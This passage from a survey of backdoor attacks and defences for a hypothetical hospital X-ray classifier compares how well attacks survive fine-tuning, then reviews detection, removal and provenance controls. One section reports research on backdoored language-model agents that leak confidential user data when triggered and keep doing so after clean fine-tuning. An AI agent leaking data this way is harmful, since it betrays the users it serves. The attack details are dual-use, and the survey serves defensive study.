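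The victim adds a new last layer and fine-tunes the whole network for 20 passes through clean data. Wang, Liu and colleagues compared their attack, TransTroj, with two older ones. BadEncoder also ties its trigger to pictures of the target class, while NeuBA ties its triggers to arbitrary features. These are average success rates over six datasets, after fine-tuning:

| Pretrained model | BadEncoder | NeuBA | TransTroj |
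|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 21.0% | 7.2% | 99.5% |
| VGG-11 | 31.1% | 55.5% | 96.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.2% | 69.0% | 99.9% |

TransTroj succeeded at least 91.5% of the time in every test. Clean accuracy mostly stayed within a point of an untampered model's, but it fell by 3.5 points in two tests on pictures of pets.

Longer fine-tuning greatly weakened NeuBA. On one dataset, its success rate fell from 97.3% after two passes to 46.3% after twelve, so a short test would have overstated the backdoor's durability. TransTroj's largest decline was about one percentage point, from 99.7% after the first pass to 98.7% after the last.

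The choice of layers mattered even to TransTroj. In one test, the developer reset some of ResNet-18's later convolutional layers to random values before fine-tuning. The attack's success rate stayed high until the developer reset the last four, when it fell from 99.7% to 32.9%. Clean accuracy also fell, from 88.3% to 79.5%, so a developer would need a good reason to reset that many layers.

The hospital's attacker could easily find ten X-rays of healthy chests in the public data. But, as with Dormant Backdoor, the researchers tested the attack only on photographs. Fine-tuning on X-rays changes the features more than fine-tuning on photographs does, so pictures that resembled the target class beforehand may no longer resemble it afterwards.

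### Clean fine-tuning of AI agents

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test on language models that act as agents, using software tools or browsing websites. When the agent reads the trigger, the backdoor makes it send confidential user information to the attacker. The attack success rate here is the share of tasks in which the agent does so.

One test used τ-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The attacker poisoned an agent on retail tasks, and the developer then fine-tuned it on up to 5,000 clean examples. Only 70 of these were about airline bookings, the agent's new job, and the rest were general examples of tool use. The backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time. In WebArena, a set of tasks on websites, the developer fine-tuned the agent on a clean version of the data that the attacker had poisoned. The backdoor's success rate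 remained at 100%.

These backdoors were unusually strong because the attacker poisoned half of its training examples in the first test and a quarter in the second. A supplier can poison that many because nobody else sees its training data. But the results don't show that a backdoor planted with only a few poisoned examples would survive as well.

Boisvert and colleagues tested a weaker backdoor, with 5% poisoned examples, against a different kind of training, in which the developer rewarded the agent for completing 200 clean retail tasks. After three passes, the agent's completion rate on test tasks rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, but the backdoor's success rate fell only from 99.7% to 99.6%. The reward depended only on finishing the task, and the trigger never appeared, so nothing in the training discouraged the behaviour. The same logic applies to a classifier, although an instruction to leak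 data is quite different from a bright mark on an X-ray.

### Updating only the final layers on private data

*Let's focus* (Arazzi, Koffas and colleagues, 2026) studies a form of training that closely matches the mixture of public and private data considered here. A central server trains a network on public data and freezes the layers that extract features. Several institutions then jointly train the final layers on their private data. The attacker is one of these institutions rather than someone with only the public data, but the experiments still show how frozen layers affect a trigger.

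When one institution in ten was dishonest, four attacks with conventional triggers, including a small square, succeeded less than 5% of the time. An attack with a trainable trigger succeeded 10% to 31% of the time. The frozen layers had never learned to respond to such patterns, so the final layers had little to learn from. The researchers' own attack puts features of the target class over the part of the image that the network relies on most. It succeeded 68.5% to 91.1% of the time on four ordinary image datasets.

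On medical images, the rates were 83.7% for colorectal tissue, 96.7% for retinal scans and 77.1% for kidney cells. These figures may overstate the backdoor's effect. If the trigger covers the main subject of an image with features of another class, a clean model could well make the same mistake, and the reported results do not include how often that happens.

Arazzi and colleagues describe their attacker as a worst case because it can inspect the network's features and gradients (the signals that drive training). They also split the same datasets into public and private data, so an outsider with X-rays from other hospitals would have data less similar to the private set.

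If the hospital group updates only the final layers of a downloaded network, it gains some protection from an attacker who poisons the images used for that update, but it becomes more vulnerable to a malicious supplier. The supplier could train the frozen layers to respond to a bright mark, and the group's training would leave that response untouched.

### How much of a developer's freedom the tests cover

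By definition, the public-data attacker needs a method that works across the choices a competent developer might make. The image experiments mostly test ResNets, VGGs and vision transformers, often on small photographs, with one training recipe for each kind of network. In TransTroj's main tests, for example, every victim fine-tuned for 20 epochs at one of two learning rates.

If an attack succeeds on all six networks in a study, it could still fail on up to 39% of the networks that developers use, at 95% confidence, since 0.61⁶ is about 0.05. That limit assumes the researchers chose the six at random, but they picked well-known networks, so it doesn't apply.

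Less studied choices, such as how the group resizes and crops images, may matter more than the type of network. If the original X-ray is 2,240 pixels wide and the group shrinks it to 224, a mark 20 pixels wide becomes 2 pixels wide. If the group crops the borders to remove printed letters, a mark in the corner disappears from both the altered training images and the insurance applicant's X-ray, and the attack fails even if the attacker guessed the architecture correctly.

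Developers often choose familiar networks and default settings. A small hospital team is more likely to download a standard ResNet than to invent an architecture, so an attack that works on a few popular networks may work against a large share of actual victims. This favours an attacker who publishes a model for anyone to use and needs only some of the users to be vulnerable, whereas an attacker who wants to fool one hospital depends on that hospital's choices.

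Flareon runs inside the victim's training code, so it depends less on guessing the victim's architecture and training settings. The same may be true of Dormant Backdoor, which is switched on by the victim's own fine-tuning.

Researchers also can't measure the two unknowns separately and add up the losses. After the same number of passes, NeuBA's average success rate was 7% on ResNet-18 and 69% on the vision transformer, while BadEncoder did better on ResNet-18. A convincing test would fix the attack first, then draw the architecture, image preparation and training settings together from the recipes that medical developers publish. It should report how often the attack fails as well as its average success rate, because an average of 80% could mean 80% success against every hospital or complete success against only four in five.

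## What private data gives the defender

The hospital group has 20,000 X-rays that the public-data attacker has never seen. If nobody has altered them, the group can use them as a trusted reference when it examines a downloaded network or its own finished classifier. They would still serve this purpose if they leaked, because a leak would help an attacker design a better trigger but wouldn't put the trigger into the group's own copies.

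Insiders and malicious training code can alter private images too, so the group can't assume these images are trustworthy. Abtahi and colleagues call it a misconception that in-house development protects against poisoning. The group should therefore set some images aside, have a radiologist check them, and keep a copy that no outside software can change.

### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

The simplest use of private images is to test the model's accuracy. Since clean images don't contain the trigger, the test can reveal tampering only through a loss of clean accuracy, which may be small. Suppose the group tests the model on n = 5,000 private images and expects an accuracy of p = 90%. The standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation in the measured accuracy, is

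√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.9 × 0.1 / 5,000) ≈ 0.0042,

or 0.42 percentage points. If tampering cost 0.3 points, the loss would be only 0.7 standard errors. An honest model would score at least that far below 90% in about a quarter of such tests. To detect a 0.3-point loss four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, the group would need about 78,000 test images, nearly four times as many as it has.

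The calculation also assumes that the group knows an honest model would score 90%. It could instead train an honest model for comparison and test both on the same images. If exactly one of the two models was right on 2% of the images, the standard error of the difference would be about √(0.02 / 5,000), or 0.2 points. A 0.3-point loss still wouldn't stand out, and two honest training runs can differ by that much.

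More test images wouldn't solve the main problem. If 10 of the 5,000 images happened to contain a mark like the trigger and the model got all 10 wrong, accuracy would fall by only 0.2 points. The group would learn more from looking at the images the model got wrong than from the overall accuracy.

Accuracy tests catch clumsy tampering, such as the attack by Choudhary and colleagues that lowered the accuracy of convolutional networks by 6 to 9 points. Private images are better than public ones for these tests because an attacker can check a model's accuracy on public X-rays before releasing it, but can't check it on the group's patients.

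### Searching for the trigger

The group can also use clean images to search for a trigger. In *DeBackdoor*, Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025) consider a developer who receives a model from a third party, can run it but not look inside, and has only a few clean images. Their program picks a possible target class and a general type of trigger, such as a patch, a faint overlay or a slight warping of the image. It adds a random trigger of that type to the clean images and measures how strongly the model favours the target class. Then it makes thousands of small changes to the trigger, keeping those that make the model favour that class more. Early in the search it also accepts some changes that don't, so that it doesn't get stuck on a mediocre trigger.

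The ordinary attack success rate is a poor guide for this search, because a slightly better trigger usually doesn't change the class of any image. Popovic and colleagues use a smoother measure. For an image x with the trigger added, let m(x) be the model's probability for the target class minus its highest probability for any other class. Then:

smoothed success rate = average of 1 / (1 + e^(−λ m(x)))

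The larger λ is, the closer this comes to a simple count of successes. If a change to the trigger moves m(x) from −0.6 to −0.4, the attack still fails on that image, but the smoothed rate rises, which gives the search a measure of its progress.

A batch of 32 clean images was enough for the search, which took about a minute per class on one graphics processor. In tests on four image datasets, with three types of trigger and two kinds of target, the search detected 74% to 100% of backdoored models and wrongly flagged at most 4% of clean ones.

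The hospital group therefore needs only a few dozen private, clean images for this kind of search. They should resemble its future patients' X-rays, and a radiologist could check them by hand. They should all show diseased chests, because Popovic and colleagues, like Abbasi and colleagues, count images that already belong to the target class.

Popovic and colleagues compare their program to antivirus software, since it finds only the types of trigger that someone has specified. It would not find the digital-signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, which provably defeats any efficient search of this kind. The program can also find triggers that nobody planted. On handwritten digits, some patches were large enough to turn another digit into an 8, so even clean models appeared to have a backdoor.

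Popovic and colleagues normally flag a model if some trigger reaches a smoothed success rate of 95%. In three of six tests of an attack that adds faint noise to each image, the backdoored models averaged only 59% to 75%, so that threshold would have missed at least some of them. Clean models averaged 10% to 16%, and a lower threshold would have separated the two groups perfectly. But a hospital with a single model and no backdoored examples wouldn't know where to set the threshold.

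### Looking for altered images in the training set

If the group trained the model itself, it can also look for altered images in the training data. A marked image of a diseased chest, falsely labelled "normal", is in the same class as the images of healthy chests, but the network classifies it by the mark. Its activations (the outputs of the network's units) should therefore differ from those for the healthy chests.

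Two established methods rely on this. Activation clustering splits the images in each class into two groups with similar activations and flags the smaller group if it is small enough. The spectral signature method finds the direction in which a class's activations vary most and flags images whose activations lie far from the class average in that direction.

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) tested both methods, and a score that combines them, on two small public benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and PneumoniaMNIST. PneumoniaMNIST has 4,708 training X-rays, shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels. The attack added a white square to images and changed their labels. The table gives averages over five runs. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random altered image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect.

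| Images | Share altered | Attack success rate | Altered images found by clustering | Spectral AUROC | Combined AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST | 1% | 98.9% | 99.6% | 0.986 | 1.000 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 5% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.940 | 0.999 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 10% | 100% | 99.5% | 0.894 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 0.934 | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 96.5% | 96.0% | 0.811 | 0.963 |
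| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 97.2% | 0% | 0.545 | 0.545 |

Both methods failed in the last row, although the backdoor worked almost every time. Let p be the share of all images that the attacker alters and q the target class's original share. Altered images then make up

ρ = p / (p + q)

of the target class. With ten equal classes and 10% altered, ρ is one half. The clustering method flags a group only if it is at most 35% of its class, a limit meant to prevent false alarms, and Tamang attributes the failure to this limit.

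The same share of altered images in the class, ρ, probably explains why the spectral method fails. If the activations of altered and clean images are a distance Δ apart, the altered ones lie (1 − ρ)Δ from the class average and the clean ones ρΔ. When ρ is one half, these distances are equal and the method can't separate the two groups.

If 50,000 of the group's images are labelled "normal", the hospital attacker's 800 altered ones make up less than 2% of that class, which is in the range where both methods did well. But Tamang's test was easy, with tiny images, a conspicuous trigger and false labels. The methods also caused some false alarms. In two of five runs on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, clustering flagged about 3% of them. If the backdoor came from a tampered network instead, the training set would contain no altered images to find.

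Neither method needs a trusted reference set, but private images could help the group interpret the results. A cluster that appears among the public "normal" X-rays and never among the private ones deserves a closer look. It might come from an attack or from another hospital's scanner. Any comparison of public and private images has this problem, because the two sets also differ for reasons unrelated to an attack.

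### Removing a backdoor

If the group suspects a backdoor in a network it can't easily replace, it can try to remove the backdoor. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves some backdoors almost intact, so researchers have designed methods that make more targeted use of clean images. One of them, fine-pruning, deletes units that stay inactive on clean images, since some of these may respond to the trigger, and then fine-tunes the rest.

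Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, start from the observation that a trigger tends to shift the features of every image in a similar way. The defender doesn't know the trigger, but can calculate the smallest shift that would move all the reference images into a given class. With φ(x) again as the features of image x, and w_k as the last layer's weights for class k, the method finds the shortest shift s_k for which

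(w_k − w_j) · (φ(x) + s_k) ≥ 0

for every reference image x and every other class j. Planting a backdoor makes its target class easier to reach, so that class should need an unusually short shift. The defender then fine-tunes the model to classify the reference images correctly both with and without this shift.

With a clean reference set equal to 5% of the training data, Iwahana and colleagues' method lowered the average success rate of six attacks on CIFAR-10 from 99.7% to 2.4%. Clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 92.2%. Other methods were less consistent. Fine-pruning cut the success rate of three of the six attacks to below 1% but left the *BadNets* patch at 100%. FT-SAM did slightly better than Iwahana and colleagues' method on CIFAR-10, with 2.0% attack success and 92.9% clean accuracy. On traffic signs, however, it left an average success rate of 34.1%, compared with 2.4% for their method.

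For the hospital group, 5% of the training data is 5,000 images, a quarter of the group's private images. However, Iwahana and colleagues assume that the reference images come from the same distribution as the training data, and 80% of the group's training images come from other hospitals.

Their rule for identifying the target class also needs a fairly large number of classes. On CIFAR-10, they flag a class if its shift is more than two standard deviations below the average. No number in a set of C can be more than √(C − 1) standard deviations from the set's average, so the rule can never flag anything in a classifier with five classes or fewer. The group could avoid this problem by starting with "normal", the most obvious target.

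These results measure only whether the original trigger still works. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, found that this can be misleading. After defences had reduced the original trigger's success to chance level, other patterns still succeeded more than 90% of the time. They explain that training creates a region of feature space that leads to the target class, and that many different changes to an image can reach it. A defence may therefore block one pattern without removing the region.

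This is a serious problem for a defender who wants proof that a backdoor is gone, but it's less useful to the insurance applicant. The researchers had full access to the model and fitted each pattern to a particular image, which nobody could do with a metal marker worn during an X-ray. A standard method for making adversarial examples worked about as well, and such methods can also fool clean models, so some of the 90% may have little to do with the backdoor. However, Abad, Franch and colleagues report that both kinds of pattern can move an image's features in the same direction as the original trigger does.

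### How far to trust published defences

Many defences do well in the papers that introduce them, but that is weak evidence that they would work in a hospital. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: The Last Line of Defense*, reviewed 183 papers on defences and ran more than 3,000 experiments. They found that 73% of the defences relied on tests with CIFAR-10 or the handwritten digits of MNIST, and only 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defence.

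They then retested 15 defences. On the 1,000-class ImageNet collection, only Metasift both stopped the attacks and kept the model useful, with an attack success rate below 1% and clean accuracy of about 71%. The others left the backdoor working, ruined the model's accuracy or didn't finish in time. Metasift checks the data before training, so it wouldn't help someone who has downloaded a finished model. It also did badly on CIFAR-100, where clean accuracy was 12.6% even without an attack.

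A defence's effect on models without a backdoor matters because a hospital would apply it to every model it checks, and most of those are probably clean. On CIFAR-100 models without a backdoor, average clean accuracy after a defence ranged from 3.6% to 82.4%. Abad, Krček and colleagues used each defence's default settings and acknowledge that careful tuning might have produced better results.

TrojAI, a larger programme announced in 2019 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, reached similar conclusions. Research teams submitted detectors, and independent testers ran them on clean and backdoored models that the teams had not seen. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes reconstructing the trigger as arguably the most successful approach, especially for larger models. Statistical analysis of the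 weights was faster, but it worked best on small models and when the teams had other models for comparison.

Many detectors overfitted to the models they were developed on. They were very sensitive to changes in learning rate and training length, so an unfamiliar training recipe can hinder the defender as well as the attacker. Some clean models also caused false alarms because they had learned accidental shortcuts that resemble backdoors. Removal methods could reduce the threat, but none guaranteed that no backdoor remained.

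If lacking the private data makes an attacker's backdoor less reliable, the backdoor may also be harder to find, though the evidence is mixed. In one of the programme's smaller tests, four detectors perfectly separated clean language models from models whose backdoors worked more than 95% of the time. The testers then tried the detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and the worst result was close to guessing. In another test, on question-answering models, weaker backdoors lowered the typical detector's AUROC by less than 0.05.

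### Controls that don't depend on detection

Reese and colleagues advise organisations to combine several safeguards, including sourcing data carefully and checking where models come from. Abtahi and colleagues propose tracking the origin of models as the main defence against supply-chain attacks on healthcare.

The group can start by recording where each image and model came from, who published it and when the group downloaded it. These records don't prevent an attack, but if one public collection turns out to contain altered images, the group can remove that collection and retrain without discarding all 80,000 public X-rays.

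The group should also save a fixed version of each collection and its checksum, so that an attacker can't alter the images after the group has checked them. The same precaution would have blocked the malicious PyTorch package of 2022, which had the right name but would not have matched the saved checksum.

A digital signature protects a model better than a checksum from the same website, since an intruder who replaces the model file could replace the checksum too. But a valid signature doesn't show that the publisher is honest or trained the model on clean data. Software should check the signature automatically, since users paid little attention to the mismatched checksum that Gu and colleagues found.

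Keeping public and private images separate also lets the group train a second classifier on its private images alone, so nothing hidden in a public collection can affect it. If both classifiers receive the insurance applicant's marked X-ray, the main one may label it normal while the second detects disease, and a radiologist can then review it. If the two disagree on 5% of 200 X-rays a day, that adds ten reviews a day. The number might be higher, since a classifier trained on 20,000 images would probably make more mistakes. The comparison fails if both classifiers start from the same tampered network or use the same malicious code.

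Abtahi and colleagues propose something similar on a larger scale, as part of a four-layer defence (monitoring, active defence, governance and system design). Their monitoring scheme, MEDLEY, compares models of different designs, ages and suppliers. To limit alarms, it looks for unusual patterns of disagreement across many patients. That might reveal a backdoor that harms a whole category of patients, but a few insurance applicants a year are unlikely to produce such a pattern. To catch this attacker, the group would have to review individual disagreements.

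The governance layer includes mandatory security tests, gradual introduction of new models and incident response plans. For system design, Abtahi and colleagues recommend models whose answers people can check against medical knowledge. For example, an orthodontic system reduces a video of a smile to 13 facial landmarks and 8 measurements, so an anatomically impossible result stands out. A chest X-ray system could likewise measure the heart and flag a "normal" result if the heart is wider than half the chest. This would catch a missed disease only if it shows up in such measurements. They have not tested MEDLEY in clinical use and don't know how many false alarms it would cause.

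Each of these controls removes a different assumption on which the attack relies:

| Control | Assumption it removes | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded origin | Altered material stays in use after someone exposes its source | Use a source that people still trust |
| Fixed version of public data | The attacker can alter images after the group has checked them | Alter images before the group downloads them |
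| Signed model file | Someone other than the publisher can change the file | Be the publisher, or steal the publisher's key |
| Separate classifier trained on private images | Altered public images affect every opinion the group gets | Tamper with code or a pretrained network that both classifiers use |
| Answers that must fit measurements | The target class alone is enough to settle the diagnosis | Hide a disease that the measurements don't reveal |
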